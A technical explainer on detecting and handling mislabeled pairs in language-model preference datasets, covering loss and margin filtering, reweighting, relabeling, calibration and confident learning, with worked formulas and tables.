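# Filtering, Reweighting and Relabeling Suspect Pairs in Preference Datasets

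## Preference pairs, suspect labels and the choices for handling them

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to train language models to give answers people prefer. Each record, a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. Researchers call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The annotator is usually a crowd worker or contractor, but in some datasets it is a language model. Some labels are wrong. One family of cleaning methods uses a model's own scores to find suspect pairs, then deletes them, gives them less weight or swaps chosen and rejected.

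In one example of a suspect label, a user who has been asking an assistant for date ideas says board games are a great one and asks if there are any others. One response offers to design a customized board game for the couple, and the other lists dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike and cooking together. The crowd worker picked the board-game response. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, count this label as a plain mistake. The chosen response answers neither reading of the slightly ambiguous question, which could be asking for other board games or for other activities.

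The pair comes from Anthropic-HH, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers chatted with language models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies or, in a separate red-teaming task, the more harmful one. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

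### How a pair trains a model

The usual way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one,

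$$m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r),$$

and the model's probability for the recorded label is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss of the pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Size of the training push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

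The last column is the slope of the loss, $\sigma(-m)$, which sets how strongly a pair affects the model. The effect is strongest when the model scores the rejected response higher. This corrects the model if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it gives the mislabeled pair several times the influence of a pair that the model already orders as labeled. Swapping the label turns $m$ into $-m$, and since $\ell(m) - \ell(-m) = -m$, a swap at a margin of −2 lowers the loss by exactly 2.

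Once the reward model exists, developers use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of that penalized problem: the best language model $\pi$ multiplies the probabilities of the starting model (the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$) by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalizes, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the score gives

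$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward normalizing term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit margin,

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right],$$

which goes into the same loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the log-probability of the chosen response has gained 20 on that of the rejected one since training began. At the very start the two models are identical, so every implicit margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69, whether the label is right or wrong. DPO has the same uneven push as reward-model training, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. So the weighting cannot simply go, even though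 it favors mislabeled pairs.

### Why labels go wrong

Haste and inattention produce slips like the one in the board-game pair. To see how common they are, Yeh and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The panel, by majority vote, preferred the rejected response in 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. With a sample this small, the first figure could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%. It also measures only how often the original labels disagreed with the panel, whose members used their own judgment of "better" and agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

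A single labeling mistake can also produce several wrong pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and a labeler who puts the best response last gets eight of them wrong.

Other pairs had no right answer to record. One user in Anthropic-HH asks whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night. Both responses go along with it, and the original form had no "both are bad" option, so the worker had to pick one. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a near tie, in which a user wants an outdoor running routine and the responses are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average margin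 across the paper's ten reward models was 0.0027.

Careful people also disagree about some pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found opposed preferences in about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and coded the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Response length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one such pair, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Vague prompts were a cause in 20% and 22% of pairs in the two samples, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

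The pairs that divided Yeh and colleagues' panel show a similar pattern: 37% of the splits came from different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% from different criteria, 28% from subjective questions and only 2% from mislabeling. A second panel agrees on glaringly mislabeled pairs, so a sample of contested pairs leaves out most labeling mistakes. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of how common mislabeling is overall.

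The last group of errors is systematic. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive responses sounded and found that tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. More annotators with the same habit would not expose such errors.

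*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which better instructions or a correction can remove, from signal, which is disagreement that comes from people's different beliefs and experiences. Swapping the label is appropriate in only some of these cases.

| Cause | What a swap does |
|---|---|
| Slip or haste | Corrects the label |
| Systematic habit, such as trusting a confident tone | Corrects the label, if the scorer does not have the same habit |
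| Nearly equal responses | Replaces one arbitrary label with another |
| Two bad responses | Trains the model towards the other bad response |
| Vague prompt | Favors the other reading of the prompt |
| Different values or tastes | Replaces one person's preference with another's |

The lower four rows usually need a different remedy: a clearer prompt, better responses, a "no preference" label, or a record of how opinions divide. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites evidence that annotation managers tend to treat every low-agreement item as an error, although widespread low agreement more likely means that the items are ambiguous or impossible to judge.

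### What agreement rates say about errors

Agreement rates from two 2022 studies did much to motivate cleaning, and Wang and colleagues cite both at the start of their argument for it. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of their crowd workers on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, where chance would give 50%. They suspected that the sample was harder than average. At OpenAI, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and labelers in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

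More recent figures are in the same range. Agreement among human annotators approached 80% on 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is more informative because it compares people's judgments with their own earlier ones. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny and the task (how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user) is personal, but the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between annotators would remain even if they all had the same tastes.

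A low agreement rate is a reason to look for wrong labels, but it can't show how many there are, because labelers can disagree without either making a mistake. If every pair has one right answer and two labelers err independently at the same rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs, so agreement of 72.6% implies that each labeler is wrong about 16% of the time. But the population may be truly divided on many pairs. If 60% of people prefer response A, a randomly chosen annotator will record B 40% of the time without making a mistake, and two such annotators will agree only 52% of the time. Agreement of 72.6% is therefore consistent with many wrong labels or none.

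### Flagging a pair

Every cleaning method involves two separate choices: how to flag suspect pairs and what to do with them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, names each method after how it flags pairs and treats removal and swapping as variants.

The simplest flag is a high loss. Loss falls as the margin rises, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss under one model gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest margin. The methods differ mainly in which model supplies the margin. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic-HH pairs in different orders and averaged their margins. The average was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs. For one prompt, about how to study efficiently for a test, it was −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the recorded label. These models had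 trained on the pairs they were judging, and training pulls each margin towards the recorded label, which can make wrong labels harder to detect.

The cutoff can be a fixed margin, such as zero, or a fixed share of the data. Yeh and Li try the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of margins. A fixed share flags as many pairs in a clean dataset as in a noisy one of the same size.

A committee vote uses several existing reward models. Yeh and Li use six public ones, and each votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. They flag a pair under one of two rules, either when all six models vote against its label or when more than half do. The remaining option is a language-model judge. Yeh and Li have GPT-4o score both responses and flag the pair if the rejected response scores higher. They present the responses in random order because such judges tend to favor a particular position.

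### Treating a flagged pair

One expression covers the treatments. Give each pair a weight $w$ and a probability $q$ that its label is backwards, and train on

$$w\left[(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\ell(-m)\right].$$

Keeping the pair unchanged means $w=1$ and $q=0$, and deleting it means $w=0$. Reweighting uses a $w$ between 0 and 1, and relabeling sets $w=1$ and $q=1$. Values of $q$ between 0 and 1 give label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues use for ambiguous pairs. At $q=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, whereas with an unsmoothed label it keeps falling as the margin grows.

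*RE-PO* (2025), a method that estimates during training how trustworthy each label is, gives an example of reweighting with a topic-classification pair from the mistral-instruct-ultrafeedback dataset. The chosen response gives the correct category but then goes on to answer unrequested problems, getting several wrong. The rejected response gives the same category and a short explanation. RE-PO assigned the recorded label a confidence of about 0.037, which leaves it very little influence on training.

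The best treatment depends on how often the flags are right. If 80 of 100 flagged pairs are mislabeled, deleting all 100 removes 80 errors but also loses 20 good pairs. Relabeling keeps all 100 and fixes the 80 errors, but makes the 20 correct labels wrong. If fewer than half of the flags are right, relabeling leaves more wrong labels than before, while deletion only wastes data. Relabeling also has nothing to fix in flagged pairs that are near ties or contain two bad responses.

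### What the different kinds of evidence measure

Researchers can measure how many errors a filter catches by planting errors in a dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, uses UltraFeedback, whose labels are derived from GPT-4's ratings, and swaps the two responses in each pair with a fixed probability between 0 and 30%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of random swap. Because the researchers know which labels they flipped, they can count exactly how many of those the filter catches and misses. But the original data already contains errors, and some flips correct them. If 10% of the original labels were wrong and 20% of all labels are flipped at random, then 2% of all pairs are counted as planted errors even though their labels are now correct. Random flips are also equally likely on obvious and subtle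 pairs, whereas tired annotators presumably make more mistakes on subtle pairs, where mistakes are harder to catch.

Human audits show how many flags are right. Auditors relabel the flagged pairs, ideally without seeing the recorded labels, and then count how often their labels agree with the scorer. They also need to check a sample of unflagged pairs to find errors that the filter missed. Auditors are no more consistent than other annotators, so a single new judgment on a close pair is weak evidence.

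Training comparisons show whether cleaning the data improves the resulting model. Yeh and Li train one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then compare their responses. This is the result developers care about, but it is indirect evidence about the labels, since a model may also improve because the filter removed correctly labeled pairs that added little to training. The result also depends on the judge. This benchmark uses the same version of GPT-4o as one of the cleaning methods and as the judge, so that method has an advantage it might not have with a human judge.

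## Theory: what a pair's loss reveals about its label

A high loss means the model gives the recorded label a low probability. The chance that the label is wrong also depends on how often annotators err and whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Loss and margin rank pairs identically

Since a lower margin always means a higher loss, each loss cutoff $L$ matches exactly one margin cutoff:

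$$\ell(m) > L \iff m < -\log(e^{L}-1).$$

For a fixed model checkpoint, dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss removes the same pairs as dropping the 20% with the lowest margin.

Small-loss selection and margin filtering thus differ only in when they score pairs and which model they use. Small-loss selection uses the model being trained and recomputes the losses during training, so a pair can be dropped and later return. Margin filtering usually scores pairs once, with a finished model.

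The equivalence no longer holds when scores are averaged. If two models give one pair margins of +4 and −4 and another pair −1 and −1, the second pair has the lower average margin (−1 against 0), but the first has the higher average loss (2.02 against 1.31). This is because strong disagreement with a label raises the loss far more than equally strong agreement lowers it. Wang and colleagues averaged margins over ten reward models. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) recommends averaging each example's loss over the course of training, since losses fluctuate from one pass to the next.

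The choice of model probably matters more. *Less is More* (2025) reports that implicit margins correlate only weakly with the margins of external reward models, although the implicit margins of a 1B and a 3B Llama model correlate strongly with each other. Small-loss selection inside a DPO run may therefore discard quite different pairs than a filter based on a public reward model would.

### Why wrong labels tend to have higher losses

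Gui and colleagues prove their results for classification in general, but the case of preference pairs is simple. If every pair has one right answer and each label is flipped with the same probability $e$, regardless of the pair's content, then a model that fits these noisy labels as well as possible, with unlimited data, gives the right answer a probability of $1-e$. A correct label then has a loss of $-\log(1-e)$, and a flipped label has a loss of $-\log e$. The flipped label has the higher loss whenever $e$ is below one half. At $e=0.2$, for example, the losses are 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a flipped one.

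The order holds even if the model is imperfect, as long as its probabilities are always off by less than $\tfrac12-e$. This limit is 0.3 when a fifth of the labels are wrong and 0.1 when two fifths are.

Real training departs from these assumptions. A large network can memorize a finite dataset, including its wrong labels, so the losses on mislabeled pairs fall too. Gui and colleagues also accept that their condition may hold for only part of the data, but argue that this is enough to pick out a clean subset.

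The error rate also varies across pairs. If annotators prefer a confident-sounding wrong answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that answer a 0.6 probability of being preferred. Among those pairs, the correct labels have a higher loss than the incorrect ones (0.92 against 0.51), so small-loss selection discards the correct labels.

### The probability that a label is flipped

Let $p$ be the scorer's probability that the chosen response really is better, formed before it sees the label. The record can come about in two ways. Either the chosen response is better and the annotator got it right, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or the rejected response is better and the annotator got it wrong, which has probability $e(1-p)$. By Bayes' rule,

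$$P(\text{flipped}) = \frac{e(1-p)}{e(1-p)+(1-e)p}.$$

If the scorer's margin $m$ is calibrated, so that $p=\sigma(m)$, this equals $\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{e}{1-e}-m\right)$. The annotators' error rate $e$ only shifts the margin by a constant.

| Scorer's $p$ | Margin | Flip probability, $e=0.1$ | Flip probability, $e=0.2$ | Flip probability, $e=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
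| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Swapping a label helps only if the label is more likely wrong than right, which requires $e(1-p)>(1-e)p$, or $p<e$. At $e=0.2$ the break-even margin is −1.39, where the scorer's 80% confidence in the opposite preference exactly offsets the annotator's 80% accuracy. A negative margin alone doesn't justify a swap, because for any pair with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5, a swap is more likely to spoil a good label than to fix a bad one. This range is wider for cleaner datasets.

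Whether to delete a pair depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with the good a correct one does. If the harm is three times the benefit, the best policy at $e=0.2$ is to keep pairs with $p$ above about 0.43, swap the labels of those below about 0.08, and delete the rest. If harm and benefit are equal, deletion is never the best option.

*RE-PO* uses the same formula during training. Its confidence in a label is one minus the flip probability, and it trains on both directions of the pair, weighting the labeled direction by the confidence and the reverse by the flip probability. For each annotator, it estimates the reliability $1-e$ as the average confidence over that annotator's labels, then recomputes the confidences and repeats. Cao, Xu and colleagues, who developed the method, prove that this loop converges to the true reliability from any starting value strictly between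 0 and 1, if the model is perfectly calibrated and $p$ isn't 0.5 for practically every pair. If it were, each confidence would equal the current reliability estimate, so the estimate would never change. They concede that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every pair its own error rate through a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight below one half reverses the label's direction.

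A single label can't reveal both how close the pair is and how careless the annotator was. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for a model of inattentive annotators. The labels determine the log-odds of a choice, but they can't separate the reward difference from the annotator's attention to it. Estimating $e$ therefore requires pooling many labels or making further assumptions.

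The two-way formula also doesn't allow for ties. At $p=0.5$ and $e=0.2$ it gives the label an 80% chance of being right, even if neither response is better. *PLC-DPO* adds a third possibility. It standardizes the implicit margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, then turns the result into weights for "clean", "flip" and "tie", with the tie weight highest when the standardized margin is near zero. Subtracting the average means that a positive but below-average margin counts as evidence for a flip. Cho, Ahn and Yun, who propose the method, describe the weights as a way to route pairs to different losses and don't claim that they are calibrated probabilities.

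### What overconfidence does to the rule

The break-even rule needs a realistic $p$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls fine-tuned transformers "almost universally overconfident" and recommends rescaling their outputs on held-out data. If a scorer's margins are twice as large as they should be, a reported $p$ of 0.05 should be 0.19, and at $e=0.2$ the flip probability is 0.52 instead of 0.83. If the margins are three times too large, the flip probability is 0.40, so the swap does more harm than good.

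Scaling every margin by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, so deleting the lowest 10% still removes the same pairs. Only rules that depend on the size of $p$ give wrong results.

The usual fix is Platt scaling, which fits $\sigma(a\,m+b)$ to pairs with known answers. *WildReward* (2026) does this for its reward models, fitting $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark's pairs and checking calibration on the other half. A single fit may not be enough, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt.

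Implicit margins also change during training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* notes that they don't equal the true log-odds during this time, and trains a small network to choose $a$ and $b$ for each pair.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out a problem with measuring calibration that is specific to preference data. If every pair lists the chosen response first, then "the first response wins" is always true, and a model can reach zero calibration error only by being certain and right about every pair. Evaluators therefore have to measure calibration another way, such as by shuffling the order of the responses. The paper also found that calibration error fell as label noise in UltraFeedback increased. That would make sense if the models started out overconfident, because noisy labels pull their probabilities towards one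 half.

The held-out labels are usually noisy too, which changes the threshold. A scorer calibrated against labels with flip rate $e$ predicts the recorded choice, so its probability is $s=e+(1-2e)p$. Setting $p=e$ gives a break-even point of $s=2e(1-e)$, or 0.32 at $e=0.2$. This is less strict than a threshold of 0.2, but still much stricter than acting on any negative margin.

If the scorer has trained on the pair, its $p$ already reflects the recorded label. The formula then counts the annotator's evidence twice and understates the chance that the label was flipped.

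### When the losses separate completely

Under a stronger assumption, no correct pair and no flipped pair would ever have the same loss. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, prove a theorem of this kind for a method that trains simulated robots from comparisons of their behavior. Suppose the loss of every correctly labeled pair is at most $\rho$. Then every flipped pair has a loss of at least

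$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

To prove the bound, let $P$ be the model's probability for the true preference in a flipped pair. With the right label, the pair's loss would be $-\ln P$, which is at most $\rho$, so $P$ is at least $e^{-\rho}$. The recorded label is the opposite one, so its probability is $1-P$, which is at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. The pair's loss under the recorded label is therefore at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$. Expanding this for small $\rho$ gives the approximation.

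| Highest loss of a correct pair ($\rho$) | Lowest possible loss of a flipped pair |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.69 ($\ln 2$) | 0.69 |
| 1.50 | 0.25 |

The groups separate only if the lower bound for flipped pairs lies above $\rho$, which means $1-e^{-\rho}<e^{-\rho}$, or $\rho<\ln 2$. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the margin, so if every correct pair has a margin of at least $M$, every flipped pair has a margin of at most $-M$. A gap exists only when $M$ is positive, and the threshold is $\ln 2$ because that is the loss at zero margin.

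The proof applies a bound on correct pairs to pairs whose labels are wrong, so the separation requires a model that already orders every pair correctly, including the mislabeled ones. That is a strong assumption about a model trained on those same labels.

Hard pairs break the assumption even without memorization. One correct pair with a loss of 1.5 raises $\rho$ to 1.5, and a flipped pair may then have any loss above 0.25, so the theorem doesn't separate correct pairs from flipped ones between 0.25 and 1.5. The proof also allows true ties, pairs whose correct label is "equal", but the loss of such a pair is never below $\ln 2$, so a single one rules out a clean separation.

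In practice, Cheng and colleagues use the bound as a starting point for a moving cutoff. They swap a pair's label only when the model gives that label a probability below one in a thousand, which is far stricter than the break-even rule requires at ordinary error rates.

### The case for keeping large reward differences

A different theoretical argument leads to a filter that doesn't look for wrong labels at all. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If a share $p$ of annotators would pick the chosen response, the average loss over many labels would be $p\,\ell(m)+(1-p)\,\ell(-m)$. Training uses $\ell(m)$ instead. Since $\ell(-m)-\ell(m)=m$, the two differ by $(1-p)m$, and the mean squared error is the average of $(1-p)^2m^2$. Lin and colleagues write this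 as

$$\left[\operatorname{Var}(p)+\left(1-\operatorname{E}[p]\right)^2\right]\times \operatorname{E}\left[m^2\right]$$

and conclude that the error is smallest when $p$ is high and varies little, as it does for pairs with large and consistent reward differences.

The derivation treats an average of products as a product of averages, which is valid only when the two factors are uncorrelated. Here they are correlated, because $p = \sigma(m)$ is a function of $m$. Substituting $\sigma(m)$ into the original difference gives $m\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0 for an exact tie, peaks at about 0.28 near a margin of 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3 and 0.07 at 4. Errors are therefore small for near ties as well as for large differences, and the argument alone doesn't justify dropping near ties.

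The filter scores both responses in each pair with an initial reward model trained on the full dataset. It keeps the pairs with the largest absolute difference between the two scores and removes those with similar scores. Because it ignores the sign of the difference, it also keeps the pairs whose scores most strongly contradict their labels, such as one with a margin of −5.

The experiments support the filter better than the derivation does. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 Anthropic-HH training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest reward differences, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest, where its repeated judgments were also more consistent.

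They then trained reward models on the 40% to 90% of the data with the largest differences, used the reward models to train language models, and compared the results with training on the full data and on random subsets. The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one, for the best-performing proportion in each case.

| Base model | Full data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
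|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The win rate of a DPO version on Llama-2 7B rose from 66.8% to 73.6%. Each win rate was measured on 512 test prompts, so its standard error is roughly 2 points, and picking the best proportion after seeing the results biases the comparison in favor of the subsets. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain gains of 5 to 11 points over the full data.

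The reason for the gains is less clear. The filtered reward models ordered test pairs about as accurately as the others, but their "calibrated accuracy" rose. This is the accuracy implied by a model's own predicted probabilities, so a model can raise it just by being more confident.

The theory leaves out two problems. First, the true reward difference is unknown, so the filter has to estimate it with a model trained on the noisy labels. If annotators favor long answers, that model may assign a large difference to a pair just because one response is longer. Second, labels on easy pairs may add little information. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much a label reveals about the reward difference $m$, is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ under the Bradley–Terry model. It is highest when the two responses are about equally likely to be preferred, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points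 out. For the same reason, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a study of how to choose pairs for annotation, advises against comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain.

Random label errors don't rescue the easy pairs. If a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped at random, the information becomes

$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\left[\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\right]^2}{s(1-s)}, \qquad s=e+(1-2e)\sigma(m).$$

| Margin | Information with no errors | Information with 20% flipped |
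|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

Noise at a constant rate removes a larger share of the information from easy pairs than from close ones. The argument for keeping easy pairs therefore needs the further premise that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. If the error rate is 40% at a margin of 0 and 5% at a margin of 2, the easier pair becomes the more informative one, with about seven times as much information. GPT-4's low agreement with the labels of close pairs fits that premise, but GPT-4 may be unreliable on those pairs too.

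*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives separate theoretical support for clear preferences. It bounds a reward model's regret, meaning the true reward lost by picking the response that the model scores highest. Without any assumption about clarity, the bound grows as the cube root of the model's mean squared error. If the best response nearly always wins by a wide margin, the exponent rises from one third towards one, because small scoring errors rarely change which response ranks first when the gaps are large. At an exponent of one, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound on the order of 0.001 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. But the assumption is about the prompts that the model will face, so deleting close pairs from the training set doesn't make those decisions any clearer.

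Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, aim to select pairs that are both reliable and informative. They found that explicit margins from a reward model and implicit margins from the model in training often contradict each other on the same pair. They score each pair by the gap between the two, so a pair ranks highly when its explicit margin is large but its implicit margin is still small. In their experiments, this beat selection by existing margin-based metrics across several base models. The method is nearly the reverse of small-loss selection, which would treat a low implicit margin as a reason to drop the pair.

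## Confident learning and scores from models that have not seen the pair

A wrong label has a high loss only until the model memorizes it. Suppose a worker clicked the wrong button, so the label favors a rude answer over a polite one. Updates from thousands of other pairs teach the reward model to score polite answers higher, while updates from this pair do the opposite. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, describe the same conflict for a photo of a bird labeled "dog". Early in training, the other pairs' updates dominate, and the mislabeled pair has a negative margin, meaning the model scores the rude answer below the polite one. As the model fits the other pairs, their updates shrink towards zero, but the mislabeled pair's updates stay large. A large network can fit that pair by using details that occur only in it,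 such as an unusual phrase. The margin then turns positive, and the model scores the rude answer higher.

Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the dataset into parts (folds), for example five, then training a model on four of them and using it to score the fifth. After five rounds, every pair has an out-of-fold score, which its own label did not influence. This takes five training runs, each on 80% of the data. Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out losses of this kind, whereas ensembles that score their own training data lack this protection.

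All pairs from one prompt should go into the same fold. One ranking mistake can create several wrong pairs, and a model trained on some of them can wrongly learn that the misranked response is bad and then score the rest as correct.

Out-of-fold scores don't expose errors that annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone, because the model learns the habit from the other folds.

### Confident learning step by step

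An out-of-fold score ranks pairs but doesn't show how many labels are wrong. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a method for estimating that number and released it as the software package cleanlab. They assume that the chance of an example being mislabeled depends only on its true class. A leopard photo may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard photo has the same chance of being labeled "jaguar".

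Confident learning needs only the recorded labels and the out-of-fold probabilities. A pair's confidence is the probability that the model gives to its recorded label. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, half labeled "first response better" and half "second response better", the threshold for "first" is the average confidence among the 500 pairs with that label, and the threshold for "second" is the average among the other 500. A pair counts as confidently "first" if the model's probability for "first" is at least the threshold for "first", and likewise for "second". If a pair meets both thresholds, it is assigned the label with the higher probability.

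Suppose the 500 pairs labeled "first" turn out as follows:

| | Confidently "first" | Confidently "second" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident counts | 300 | 60 | 140 |
| After rescaling to 500 | 417 | 83 | – |

The model is confident about 360 pairs and contradicts the label of 60 of them, an estimated error rate of 60/360, or 16.7%. Rescaling applies that rate to all 500 pairs, which gives about 83 errors. The same calculation for the pairs labeled "second" completes the table.

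One pruning rule then removes the 83 pairs with the lowest confidence, which are the 60 confident disagreements and the 23 least confident of the 140 undecided pairs. The paper's default rule removes only the 60 confident disagreements. Northcutt and colleagues also test a rule that ranks examples by the gap between the two classes' probabilities, but with two classes this gives the same order as ranking by confidence.

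Average confidence makes a useful threshold because, unlike a fixed cutoff, it adjusts to the model. If a model is overconfident about one class, its average confidence for that class is higher, so an example needs a higher score to be counted as confidently in that class.

Northcutt and colleagues planted errors in 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Removing the images with the lowest confidence caught 93% to 96% of the wrong labels, depending on how the errors were spread over the classes, but about a third of the removed images had correct labels. Retraining on the rest still raised test accuracy from about 78% to 90%. The method assumes that an image's chance of being mislabeled depends only on its class, and the planted errors fit that assumption.

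Real errors were harder to find. The researchers checked 500 images that the method had flagged in ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and found a problem with 58% of them. That figure includes images with several valid labels and overlapping classes, so the share of plain labeling errors was lower. Among Amazon reviews, the method often wrongly flagged sarcastic ones because it relied on a simple text classifier that treated sarcasm as literal.

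### What changes for preference pairs

"First" and "second" are arbitrary positions. Many preference datasets list the chosen response first in every record, which leaves only one class and nothing for the method to compare. Entering each pair in both orders fixes this and makes the two classes mirror images. They then share one threshold and one flip rate. With $m_i$ for the out-of-fold margin of pair $i$ and $N$ for the number of pairs,

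$$t=\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(m_i),\qquad \hat e=\frac{D}{A+D},$$

where $A$ counts the pairs with $\sigma(m_i)\ge t$ and $D$ those with $\sigma(m_i)\le 1-t$. Pruning removes the $\hat e N$ pairs with the lowest margins. For preference data, confident learning is therefore an out-of-fold margin filter that chooses its own cutoff.

The cutoff works well if every pair has a clear right answer and annotators flip labels at a constant rate $e$. A model that fits these labels perfectly gives correct labels a probability of $1-e$ and flipped labels a probability of $e$, so the threshold is $t=(1-e)^2+e^2$. A label counts as a confident disagreement when its probability is at most $1-t=2e(1-e)$, which is also the break-even point for swapping labels with a scorer calibrated against noisy labels. The probability of every flipped label falls below this cutoff, and the estimate $\hat e$ equals $e$.

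Real errors probably concentrate on close pairs, which can make the estimate badly wrong. In the following table, the model again fits the label frequencies perfectly.

| Dataset | Threshold $t$ | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair clear, 20% flipped | 0.68 | 20% | 20% |
| Half clear with 5% flipped, half close with 35% flipped | 0.73 | 20% | 5% |
| Opinion split 60–40 on every pair, no mistakes | 0.52 | 0% | 40% |

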